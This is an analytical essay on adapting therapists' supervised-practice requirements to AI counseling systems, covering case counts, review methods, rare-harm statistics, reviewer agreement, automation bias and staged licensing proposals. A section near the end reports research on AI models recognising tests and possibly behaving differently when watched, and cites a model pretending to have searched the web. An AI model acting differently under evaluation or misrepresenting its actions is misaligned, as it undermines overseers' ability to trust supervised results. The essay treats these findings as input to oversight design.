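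Other research also gives little reason to expect therapists to improve through experience alone. A German team repeated the analysis and largely found no association between experience and results, according to *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. Heinrich and colleagues found no link between the number of clients a therapist had already guided through the online program and how well later clients did. But every client in that program worked through the same material, which left the therapist less room to make a difference.

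Several studies have compared trainees directly with experienced therapists. Hiltunen and colleagues cite Swedish research in which trainees' clients did as well as those of licensed therapists. In their own study, the clients of 20 trainees improved on seven of nine symptom scales after about 11 sessions, but the study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to therapy. *An exploratory study of the relevance of therapy format and therapist' training* (2025) suggests that the amount of formal training may matter little even in cognitive behavioral therapy for psychosis.

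Some researchers went further and used helpers with no training in therapy. Polipo, Springinsfeld and colleagues (2026), in *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence*, describe a well-known experiment at Vanderbilt University. Students with interpersonal difficulties saw either a highly experienced therapist or a college professor twice a week for three to four months. Colleagues had picked out the professors as warm and trustworthy. Both groups improved more than the control groups, with no significant difference between the therapists' students and the professors' students.

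A later trial, *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status*, examined training and personal skill separately. Anderson and colleagues tested the interpersonal skills of doctoral students, some in clinical psychology and others in subjects such as biology. Twenty-three of them then saw two clients each for seven sessions. Clients of the more skillful students improved more, while training made a negligible difference. As Polipo and colleagues point out, studies like these are too small to detect modest effects, and the clinical students had completed only two years of their program.

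Practice may need more structure than ordinary work provides. Musicians repeat a difficult passage and get immediate feedback, but a therapist rarely learns what would have happened after a different reply. *Does Practice Make Perfect?* (Lagerberg, Boswell and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of more structured practice with 37 therapists. One group role-played difficult moments online for eight weeks and got feedback from peers. Clients did not rate their relationship with these therapists any higher afterwards, and the trend was slightly negative. The same paper describes a Canadian agency that combined such practice with regular tracking of client outcomes. Its outcomes improved by 0.035 standard deviations a year for seven years, almost three times as fast as outcomes declined in Goldberg and colleagues' study, but the agency had no control group.

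### Rare harm and unsupervised novices

A defender of the hours requirement could reply that its main purpose is to prevent disasters, which hardly affect average symptom scores. If a trainee helps 99 clients and sexually exploits the hundredth, the average will look fine. As with the chatbot trials, the research covers too few clients to detect rare harm. The studies Schreyer and colleagues collected reported on 2,282 clients, so a harm that affected one client in 1,000 would appear about twice.

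Evidence from medicine partly supports this reply. Snowdon and colleagues cite an earlier review that linked supervision to fewer deaths and other bad outcomes in high-risk procedures such as surgery. In their own review, 12 of 14 studies found that supervision improved how health workers delivered care, such as resuscitation and emergency treatment, but only three of six found that it improved patients' health. Direct supervision of junior doctors in an outpatient clinic changed neither. That clinic is probably a closer match for counseling than an operating room. Unlike a surgeon, who can see bleeding and stop it, a counselor may not notice a mistake until the client fails to return.

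Another reply is that the comparisons leave out the people whom the rules are meant to keep from working alone. Trainees at the American counseling center and the Swedish training center had supervisors. If their clients did as well as those of experienced therapists, supervision may be the reason. The Vanderbilt professors were closer to unsupervised novices, but the researchers had chosen them for their warmth and assigned them students with fairly general problems. Their success is weak evidence of how an average graduate would do alone with a suicidal client.

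Both replies are reasonable, but they support supervision in general, not a particular number of hours. Schreyer and colleagues had too few studies to test whether more supervision works better. Rare harms also don't justify having a supervisor who sees 2.5% of sessions, because that supervisor would probably miss a single disastrous session unless the trainee mentioned it.

### Screening and habits

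The Vanderbilt and Anderson experiments suggest that choosing the right people could matter more than training them, and therapists do seem to differ in how much their clients improve. *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* sorted 61 therapists by their results with depressed clients. The mean recovery rate was 64% for the eight above-average therapists and 26% for the ten below-average ones. According to *Predicting treatment success and failure* (2025), clients of the top quarter of therapists had improved as much by the second session as clients of the bottom quarter had by the tenth.

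Sorting therapists by their results exaggerates such gaps, because some land at the top or bottom partly by luck. In Goldberg and colleagues' data, differences between therapists explained only about 1% of the variation in how much clients improved. Heinrich and colleagues note that many studies of face-to-face therapy have found higher figures, up to 15%.

Even if some therapists get much better results than others, a supervisor may have trouble telling which ones do. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024) had 29 Swedish therapists treat an actor in a role-play, and experts rated their competence. About three-quarters passed. The ratings did not predict how well the therapists' real clients did, although the sample was small. A supervisor who relies on the same kind of impression could hold back a trainee whose clients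 are improving and approve one whose clients are not. Tracking client outcomes would help, but a trainee may treat only about 125 clients over 1,000 sessions, which is enough to identify a very poor therapist but not to rank the rest.

There is less evidence on professional habits, and it is not encouraging. Bergvall and colleagues cite a survey of 317 cognitive behavioral therapists in which only 11% often used the treatment protocols for their method, and 30% never did. A few years after training, other therapists reported using only some of the techniques they had learned. Supervision may have to continue for its effects to last, which is an argument for some form of review after full licensure.

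### What the hours can lend to AI

States could reasonably require similar supervision for AI systems, with a licensed person who follows real cases, has the power to intervene and shares responsibility for the result. The case for copying the number of hours is much weaker. Research has not established that 3,000 hours is the right amount for people, and the same number would represent a different kind of experience for an AI system, which could complete Alaska's client hours by holding 1,000 hour-long conversations at once, without seeing any client twice.

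A human trainee's schedule also limits how much harm the trainee can do. Someone who sees ten clients a week can harm only a few before a supervisor notices, and two years is long enough for some clients to relapse or complain. A rule for AI would have to explicitly set a maximum number of clients, a minimum supervised period, and how many cases a person must review.

Teaching is the purpose of supervised practice that is hardest to transfer to AI. A trainee can apply a supervisor's comment in the next session, though there is little evidence that this helps later clients. A language model usually doesn't retain a correction unless its developer changes the model, its instructions or the information it can draw on. Screening may transfer better. An AI system can treat enough people in a few weeks for a reviewer to measure its results far more precisely than a supervisor can measure a trainee's,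 if someone follows up with the clients.

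## Supervised practice for an AI system: how many cases, who reviews, what counts as passing

### Counting cases instead of hours

An AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once, so it could complete 3,000 hours in an afternoon, all with college students who are nervous about exams. A rule for AI would therefore have to require a number of cases instead of a number of hours, and specify which kinds of clients those cases must include.

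Alon Bergman, who co-wrote one proposal for licensing medical AI, told Penn LDI that a system should have to perform adequately on a set number of patients, with human clinicians reviewing the cases. Utah's trials of AI prescription renewal also use thresholds based on the number of cases.

A case in medicine may be a single decision, such as whether to renew a prescription. In counseling it could be one reply, one conversation or one client's whole treatment. If a case is one reply, 250 cases might come from the same five clients. A system that misjudges a client in the first session will probably misjudge the same client in the second, so those replies are much weaker evidence than 250 replies to different people. One client followed for a fixed period, say eight weeks, is a better unit, and it would also capture some of the harm that develops slowly. The system could treat all 250 clients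 during the same eight weeks.

The mix of clients matters as much as the number. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses, with 100 patients of a Boston primary care clinic. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. The researchers accepted only patients who had a single complaint, spoke mainly English and could use a computer instead of a phone. They excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose complaint concerned mental health. The participants were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients.

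These were sensible precautions for a first study, but a license based on such cases should cover only similar patients. A board could set a minimum number of cases for each group the license would cover. In counseling, these groups might include teenagers, people who write in a second language, people with psychosis, and clients at low, moderate and high risk of suicide.

### Before the client sees a reply, or afterward

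The safest form of supervision is for a clinician to approve everything before it reaches the client. This works well for prescription renewals because a patient can usually wait a few hours, and it could work for counseling by email. It is much harder in a live conversation because the client has to wait for each reply. If a session contains 40 replies and a reviewer needs one minute for each, the client spends 40 minutes waiting, and someone having a panic attack may leave rather than wait.

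Some companies have tried to review replies almost live. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Mo, a medical chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. Fifteen minutes is fast for a doctor with other work, but a client could act on bad advice in that time. Mo also excludes high-risk conversations, where supervision would matter most.

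Vedadi and colleagues, mostly at Google, tried to avoid the delay by separating the conversation from the advice. Their version of AMIE interviewed the patient but was not allowed to offer a diagnosis or a treatment plan. It then drafted a case note and a message to the patient, which a physician could later edit, approve or reject. In 60 scenarios with actors as patients, this took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in earlier research. A counseling service could handle intake interviews the same way, but not counseling itself, because the conversation is the treatment.

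Another option is to let the AI system reply immediately while a clinician watches. In the Boston study, a physician followed every conversation over a video call and could stop it if, for example, the patient seemed distressed or AMIE's advice seemed dangerous. Afterward, the physician corrected any errors with the patient. Paying a clinician to watch every conversation, like supervising a human trainee live, is affordable for the first 100 conversations but too expensive for the next 100,000.

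Reading a transcript after a session takes less time than sitting through the session. The reviewer can't prevent the first harm but can still call the client, correct the advice and stop the system from repeating the mistake. This only works if someone reads the transcript. In the Boston study, the clinicians who later saw the patients received AMIE's transcript and summary before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to review either.

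A reviewer who read an AI-written summary instead of the transcript would save time but could miss the errors they were looking for. In *CAIA in Practice* (Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues, 2026), 34 professional counselors used CAIA, which condenses email exchanges, with students who played clients. Some counselors complained that it added information that wasn't in the messages and missed crucial facts. CAIA ran on a small model from 2025, and a current one would probably make fewer such errors, but a reviewer should still work from the client's own words.

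Random sampling takes even less reviewer time. If a system holds 10,000 conversations a month and reviewers read 5% of them, those 500 are enough to estimate how often common problems occur. But a single disastrous conversation has only a 5% chance of being read, so sampling protects future clients more than the client in the conversation. Reviewers should draw the sample after the conversations end, so that neither the company nor the system can treat the sampled clients differently. Software can screen the conversations that nobody reads.

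### What 250 cases can show

A supervised period could have several stages of review, with the strictest first. The Utah Department of Commerce describes such a rule for an AI system that renews psychiatric prescriptions. A physician reviews the first 250 cases before the prescriptions go out, and agreement with the system must exceed 98%. Physicians review the next 1,000 cases after the prescriptions go out, and agreement must exceed 99%. They then review a random sample each month.

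Exactly 98% of 250 is 245, so a system passes with at least 246 agreements, or at most four disagreements. A system whose true rate of disagreement is 2% or higher could still pass by luck. The usual way to allow for luck is to find the true rate at which a system would have only a 5% chance of doing this well. For four disagreements in 250 cases, that rate is about 3.6%. A pass therefore supports the claim that physicians would disagree with the system in less than about 3.6% of similar cases, which is nearly twice the 2% that the rule seems to imply.

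The table shows how often systems with different true rates would pass.

| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing with 250 cases |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89% |
| 2% | 44% |
| 3% | 13% |
| 5% | 0.5% |

The rule is good at stopping a system with a 5% rate, but it would also fail about one in nine systems with a 1% rate. A company whose system failed would want to try again, but unlimited attempts would weaken the threshold, because a system with a 3% rate has about an even chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Stopping early after a good run would also make it easier for a weak system to pass. A board would have to fix the number of cases in advance and count failed attempts, or use a statistical method designed for repeated looks at the data.

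Serious harm needs a separate calculation because even one instance in 250 cases could be too many. Suppose a system causes serious harm in a fraction q of cases, and that the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in N cases is (1 − q) multiplied by itself N times. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

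q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If an AI system completes 250 cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. In the Boston study, the supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation, so the limit is about 3%. However, the researchers switched AMIE to a smaller, faster model after 50 conversations. If the two versions count as different systems, each has only 50 conversations without a stop, and the limit for each is about 6%.

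A clean record of 250 cases says little about harms that are rarer than 1 in 100.

| True rate of serious harm | Chance that 250 cases contain none | Chance that 1,250 cases contain none | Clean cases needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | Almost 0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 29% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 88% | 29,956 |

The last column uses the usual 95% confidence, and *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same figure of 2,995 for a different rare error, falsely accusing a person of using AI-written text. A regulator might want more certainty. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That regulator would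 need about 9,200 clean tests to guard against a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 92,000 for 1 in 10,000.

Nobody asks a human trainee for this much evidence. A trainee who treats 125 clients without seriously harming any of them has shown only that their true rate of serious harm is probably below 2.4%. But a human counselor with a hidden flaw might see a few thousand clients in a career, while every copy of an AI system has the same flaw. If serious harm occurred with 1 in 10,000 clients, most human counselors would never cause it, but an AI system with a million clients would harm about 100 of them.

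A popular service could easily find 30,000 clients, but reviewing their cases would be hard. Even at ten minutes per client, the review would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years for one person working full time. Reading eight weeks of a client's conversations would take far longer than ten minutes.

### More of the dangerous cases

Reviewers can save time by concentrating on the clients most likely to come to harm. Suppose 5% of a system's clients are at high risk of suicide, and the system seriously mishandles 1 in 50 of them and no one else. It then seriously mishandles 1 in 1,000 clients overall, and a random sample of 250 clients has a 78% chance of including none of these cases. If the reviewers instead choose 250 high-risk clients, the chance of missing the problem falls below 1%.

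To estimate the overall rate, the reviewers must correct for having chosen so many high-risk clients. Otherwise, a company could look worse than its competitors only because its reviewers chose more of them. If the reviewers found no harm among the 250, the rate in that group would probably be below 1.2%. Because the group makes up 5% of all clients, it would add less than 0.06 percentage points to the overall rate, or about 1 client in 1,700.

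This method finds problems only in the groups that someone thought to examine. A review of 250 clients at risk of suicide might miss harm to people with eating disorders. The method also requires knowing who is at high risk before the review. In the Boston study, two patients had to leave partway through because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their records, a pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. Clients also often hide suicidal thoughts, so a group chosen from intake forms would leave out some of the people in most danger.

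Simulated clients can provide as many dangerous cases as a reviewer wants, without putting anyone at risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) used AI models to play ten clients with different levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with general-purpose chatbots. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, which all now have successors. Clinicians rated how the chatbots handled each of five aspects of safety, such as asking directly about suicidal thoughts, and 24% of the ratings were in the worst category, high potential for harm.

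Clinicians found the simulated clients only partly convincing, typically rating the realism of their communication 3 out of 5. Some clients were meant to disclose suicidal thoughts openly and others to hint at them, but clinicians' ratings of openness matched the intended level only 37% of the time. When clinicians disagreed with the researchers' intended risk level for a client, they usually rated the risk lower. A system could therefore pass a test full of supposedly high-risk clients even if clinicians would consider few of them high-risk.

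Running more simulations with the same ten characters would not solve this. A thousand conversations with one invented client mostly show how the system treats that client, so they shouldn't count as a thousand cases in the formula.

In a method OpenAI tested in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an unreleased model wrote the next reply in earlier ChatGPT conversations from which identifying information had been removed. The researchers counted problems in these replies to forecast how common they would be after release, then checked the forecasts once the model was released. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst was for a form of deception in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, which was 21 times as common as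 predicted, probably in part because the test setup differed from real use.

With clients' consent, a counseling company could use old sessions in this way, choosing the moments when a client first mentioned self-harm. But the method tests only one reply at a time, so it couldn't show whether a client would come to depend on the system. A million simulated conversations would also probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million, as Williams and colleagues point out. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimate, as in the suicide example. Simulated and replayed cases can reveal a dangerous flaw before it affects any client, but they can't replace counting what happens to real clients.

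### When agreement is not correctness

The calculations so far treat each disagreement as the AI system's error and each agreement as a correct decision, but either assumption can be wrong. Suppose a system is right in 99% of cases and its reviewer is right in 95%, and they make their mistakes independently. They will disagree in about 6% of cases, so the system will almost certainly fail a rule requiring 98% agreement, even though it is more accurate than the reviewer. If a system does reach 98%, the cases may be so easy that both are nearly always right, they may make the same mistakes, or the reviewer may be going along with the system.

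Reviewers may be able to agree almost perfectly on prescription renewals, but not on a counselor's replies. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI-written replies to mental health questions on eight scales, after training together for 90 minutes. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 means that the differences in scores come entirely from the replies and 0 means that they come entirely from the raters and chance. Anything below 0.40 is usually considered poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies involving hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, where a safety rule would depend most on their agreement.

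Much of the disagreement came from different ideas of good practice. One psychiatrist gave a high score for professional boundaries only if the AI explicitly reminded the user that it was not a professional, and so gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5. Another thought it was enough for the AI to suggest professional help and not claim to be a therapist. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the second gave a 4. The same system could therefore pass or fail depending on the reviewer, so a board should assign reviewers itself instead of letting the company choose them, and should assign more than one to at least some cases.

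More specific instructions seem to help. The clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues used a detailed form that defined safe and unsafe behavior, and they got feedback after each set of 30 conversations. Their agreement score was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists scored 0.15 on a closely related measure. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, and all the clinicians in the Bentley study worked for the company that ran it. Even with the form and feedback, the three clinicians who rated each conversation were unanimous on only 75% of the ratings. When two of them disagreed, the most common split was between best practice and high potential for harm.

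An overall agreement rate of 98% is an unrealistic standard for counseling, since qualified clinicians do not agree with one another that often. A board could instead ask narrower questions that reviewers can answer from a transcript, such as whether the system asked about suicide when the client hinted at it, provided a working crisis number, handed over the case when it should have, or invented a fact about the client. Agreement on these questions would be a weaker measure of whether the counseling was good, but its meaning would be clearer.

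The agreement rate also depends on what counts as agreement. In Google's oversight study, physicians accepted 93.3% of AMIE's draft messages to patients, but this includes drafts they edited first. They judged that only 55% of cases needed no clinically significant edits. If an important edit counted as a disagreement, the system's agreement rate would be closer to 55% than 93%.

The study also compared AMIE with nurse practitioners and physician assistants who worked under the same restrictions. The physicians accepted 93.3% of this group's messages, the same rate as for AMIE, even though AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 82% of the scenarios and the human group's in 63%. The acceptance rate did not reflect this difference at all. It may have reflected more of it in real practice, where physicians could have contacted the patients or ordered tests, which the study did not allow.

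The supervising physicians' edits also did not reliably improve AMIE's diagnoses. When independent physicians compared the diagnoses before and after editing, they found no improvement in 93.3% of scenarios, and in 21.7% the edits made the diagnoses worse. Supervision was still useful, because the physicians often corrected invented facts and added safety advice. But when a supervisor overrules an AI system, someone still has to find out which was right. A board could check a sample of cases by asking a separate panel to judge them or by following the clients for several weeks.

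### Reviewers who stop checking

Reviewers may also agree with an AI system because of automation bias, which researchers studied in pilots and soldiers long before chatbots. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people are especially likely to skip their own check under mental strain. A reviewer near the end of a long list of transcripts is likely to be under that kind of strain. Accurate systems may make the bias worse, because a reviewer who has just approved 49 good replies has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

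Training does not eliminate automation bias. NEJM Clinician describes a trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked on six fictional cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers had inserted serious errors into its suggestions for half the physicians, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

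*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and decided again. Overall accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, but the system's wrong answers could also persuade physicians who had been right. When a physician had been right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

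These numbers are small, and the physicians judged for themselves which sources were supportive, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the experiment was fairly favorable to the reviewers because they committed to an answer before they saw the system's. Someone who reads an AI counselor's reply first has no independent answer to defend.

Pathologists were less easily swayed in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where they estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples with AI advice. They changed a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) and a wrong judgment to a correct one in 29. Harmful changes were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

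This kind of bias can make an agreement threshold unreliable. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 5% of cases. If the reviewers catch every error and never reject a correct answer, the system has less than a 1% chance of passing the 250-case rule. If they catch only 35% of the errors, about the rate at which the dermatology physicians resisted wrong answers that seemed well supported, they will disagree with the system in fewer than 2% of cases on average. Its chance of passing then rises to 56%, even though it is just as dangerous as before.

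The closest evidence from counseling comes from a WhatsApp crisis hotline in India. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI tool that drafts a reply when a counselor asks for one. The counselor can send, edit or discard the draft, so a human reviews every reply before the client sees it. Of 56 counselors who answered a survey, 98% found the tool helpful and 79% said it reduced their stress.

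The researchers looked at 94,209 messages from 108 counselors, who had substantially edited the draft in 29.5% of them. The other 70.5% includes both drafts that counselors rejected and drafts that they sent almost unchanged, so it does not show how often they agreed with the drafts, although the researchers report that counselors frequently accepted the suggestions. The most common edit was to remove a question, in 55% of edited messages, and a third of edited messages had an expression of empathy removed. Many of these changes probably reflected the counselor's personal style, so the number of edits is not a count of errors.

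The counselors' reasons for using the tool are more worrying. Seventeen of the 20 the researchers interviewed described turning to it when they felt overloaded, for example while handling several clients at once. If counselors are meant to check the AI, they are doing so when they are least able to. More than half of those interviewed also worried about losing their own skills, which they would need to recognize a bad draft. Even so, a tired counselor may well write a better message with a draft than without one, and some counselors said the tool had caught important details they missed. The study did not measure how clients fared.

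Several precautions would make a supervised period more trustworthy. Reviewers could record their own view of a client's risk before they see the AI system's assessment, and the board could compare the system with that first judgment instead of the reviewer's final one. The board could also limit how many transcripts a reviewer reads in a day and plant errors in some of them. If reviewers caught only 12 of 20 planted errors, the board would have reason to doubt a 98% agreement rate. The planted errors would have to resemble the system's real mistakes, because reviewers who catch an obvious error may still miss a subtle one.

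Even careful reviewers may not improve the result. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials, the latest from 2026, in which physicians working with AI did not reliably outperform AI alone. The trials tested whether physicians improve medical decisions, whereas a supervisor in a licensing scheme also collects evidence and can end the supervised practice. The results are still a reason to measure what reviewers contribute rather than assume that any human check makes a system safer.

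### The same conduct after supervision ends

A supervised period is useful only if the system behaves much the same afterward. Human trainees know when a supervisor is watching and may behave better then, but that is hard to keep up for 18 months. AI models can also often distinguish a test from ordinary use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own past interactions, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests and mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests.

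Showing that a model can recognize a test does not prove that it acts differently during one. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, describes how recognition could distort results. A model might behave better because someone is judging it, or worse because it has concluded that nothing real is at stake. The ability also takes several forms. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 openly available models and warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which form the researchers measured.

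Some recent results are more reassuring. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often in its developers' safety tests as in normal use, except in one test that tried to trick it into breaking its rules. The report acknowledges that a model may notice a test without mentioning it. In OpenAI's experiments, models showed far fewer signs of test awareness in replayed real conversations than in traditional tests, at rates close to those in ordinary use.

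Supervised practice has an advantage here because its clients are real. A company could still give the system clues that it is being supervised, for instance by mentioning a reviewer or a special mode in its instructions. The supervised version should therefore use the same instructions, tools and model as the version clients will use later. This is easier when review happens after the conversation. If a clinician edits replies before they are sent, the client responds to the clinician's words, and the rest of the conversation no longer shows what the system would have done alone.

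An AI system's conduct can also change for reasons other than recognizing a test. New clients may bring different problems, and companies often adjust a system's instructions after release. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical problem varied more during one model's lifetime than from one model to the next, although changes to the instructions may explain some of this. A clean record in March may therefore be weak evidence of how the system will behave in September.

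A board could check for such changes by continuing to review random samples after supervision ends, using the same questions and, if possible, the same reviewers. Suppose serious errors appeared in 1% of supervised conversations and 3% of later ones. With 1,000 conversations in each sample, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, and the board would have grounds to bring the supervisor back.

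## Probationary licenses and the proposals to license AI in stages

An AI system needs legal permission to treat people while it is under review. Human trainees get that permission from a probationary license, and since 2024 four groups have proposed a similar status for clinical AI. The groups disagree about how closely someone must watch a new system and who decides when supervision can end.

### What the license does for human trainees

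Associate counselors in Texas may assess clients, plan their treatment and see them alone, but only while they have a supervisor. If the supervisor retires, the associate has to find another before seeing more clients, even if the work was going well.

The license also expires after 60 months, which leaves time for part-time work or a long illness. Associates who haven't finished by then must apply again. The deadline makes it harder for clinics to keep people as low-paid permanent trainees. If the trainee, the supervisor and the board all do nothing, the permission to practice lapses.

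A probationary license can end early for misconduct, but it is usually upgraded to a full license. The upgrade requires no new test of skill, so a supervisor who doubts a trainee has to raise the problem before the trainee completes the hours.

Apart from a few exclusions, the same rules apply to all counseling under an associate license. An associate may see a suicidal client in the first week and must still be supervised in the last week, even when teaching someone a breathing exercise.

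### Independence one task at a time

Medical training makes finer distinctions about how much independence a trainee has. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed dividing a doctor's work into "entrustable professional activities", such as admitting a patient or handing patients over at the end of a shift. Supervisors then decide, on a five-level scale, how much independence a trainee has earned in each activity. The right-hand column of the table illustrates what each level might mean for an AI counselor.

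| Level | Medical trainee | AI counselor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observes only | Drafts replies that no client sees |
| 2 | Acts with a supervisor present | Replies while a clinician watches or approves each message |
| 3 | Acts with a supervisor quickly available | Replies alone, with a clinician on call who reads the transcripts |
| 4 | Acts without supervision | Replies alone, with occasional checks of random samples |
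| 5 | Supervises others | Reviews the work of other AI systems |

A resident may be at level 4 for taking a medical history but level 2 for telling a family that someone has died. Besides skill, supervisors consider whether the trainee admits mistakes and calls for help in time, because a slightly less able resident who calls may be safer than a brilliant one who doesn't. For an AI system, the closest equivalent is reliably escalating to a human.

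Grading each task separately probably suits AI even better than it suits people, because an AI system's success at a hard task is weaker evidence that it can do an easy one.

Supervision can also continue throughout a career. In most states, physician assistants work under an agreement with a physician, which typically covers the tasks they may perform and how the physician will oversee them. Some states require a similar agreement for nurse practitioners, and several require one only at the start of a career. Illinois, for example, allows most nurse practitioners to work without one after 4,000 hours of clinical experience and 250 hours of further training. As with physician assistants, a state could license an AI system for useful work without ever planning to remove its supervisor.

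### Exams, a residency and a limited license

David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel published the earliest of the four proposals in the journal NEJM AI in 2024. *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) describes a newer version published in JAMA Health Forum. An AI tool would take the certification exams that human clinicians take, then work under expert clinicians in an arrangement like a residency, the years of supervised hospital work that follow medical school. Retraining and recertification would continue after that.

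Blumenthal, a Harvard physician, ran federal health IT policy under President Obama. Patel oversaw digital health at the FDA before moving to Google, which develops the diagnostic system AMIE and so has a commercial interest in how regulators treat such products. They call their plan "not a regulatory scheme but an oversight mechanism." That description leaves open who could stop a company from selling a system that failed. They suggest either the FDA or a new public-private review board that could certify and decertify.

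Eric Bressman, an internist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra, who study health law and policy, propose licensing AI in stages. Trang (2025) describes their proposal in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* The developer would apply for a license for its base model. The model would first take "AI national board examinations" in specific skills, such as reading images. It would then enter a "residency", a supervised pilot in nationally accredited health systems with AI expertise.

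A model that did well would get a license listing its approved functions, the patients it may serve and how independently it may act. It would come with guidance on how closely a clinician should oversee each function. Penn LDI adds that each hospital or clinic would then decide which approved functions to allow locally. Hospitals already do this with doctors. For example, a surgeon's state license covers surgery in general, but a hospital grants "privileges" for particular operations and can withdraw them if results are poor. Similarly, a clinic might let a licensed AI system take histories but not adjust doses, or switch it off if its results worsened.

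Ideally, a new federal digital licensing board would run the scheme. The FDA could still assess systems before release, so developers would not have to apply to 50 states, and state medical boards could handle discipline.

Alon Bergman, a Penn health economist, wrote the proposal in JAMA with Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, and Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser. Their proposal is meant for more independent systems. IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) quotes their definition of autonomous clinical AI as agents that decide about care "without per-case clinician review."

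Bergman illustrated the steps to Penn LDI with an AI system for a rural health center that has lost most or all of its physicians. The system would have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination, plus any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients in the clinic while human clinicians reviewed the cases. If it did well, it would get a license for that setting and a defined scope, such as taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing without a clinician. The license would expire after a year or two unless renewed.

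The median exam score is a stricter standard than human applicants face, since many people who score below it still become doctors. Language models do well on exams, though, so most of the screening would have to happen during the supervised period.

Bergman's example also has a practical problem, because a clinic without doctors has nobody to supervise a trainee. It could hire remote reviewers, but they could not examine a patient when the transcript looked wrong. The accredited centers in the other proposal would have plenty of experts, but a system that did well with patients at a teaching hospital might do worse at a rural clinic. Bergman acknowledges this general problem and wants every institution to test a system on its own patients. It may be best to combine the two proposals, with a residency at an accredited center and then a shorter supervised period at each new kind of site.

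Even co-authors Wachter and Emanuel disagree about what supervision is for. Wachter has argued that the best care will come from physicians who use AI, and that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel helped write an August JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, that rejects this view. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the essay predicts that superior autonomous AI will be ready for some, maybe many, medical workflows by 2030 and warns that keeping humans involved could make results worse. If Emanuel is right, supervision is mainly a test and should end once the system passes, but if Wachter is right, it is part of good care and should continue. A license that specifies the amount of supervision for each task could work in either case, but Emanuel and Wachter would set the levels very differently.

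### The Cicero Institute's model bill

The fourth proposal is a complete draft law. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), version 2.0, would create a new kind of state-licensed health care provider, a company that delivers clinical services through AI. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale founded the institute, a conservative think tank. In its summary, the institute presents the bill partly as a way to relieve doctor shortages and partly to give investors certainty.

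The license would have two parts. A class describes the kind of service, and class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring that do not involve making a diagnosis. A modifier sets the level of autonomy:

| Modifier | What the AI system may do |
|---|---|
| L0 | Work that needs no license, for companies that want one anyway, for example to get paid by insurers |
| L1 | Advise on critical or urgent conditions |
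| L2 | Diagnose or treat under a human clinician who can intervene |
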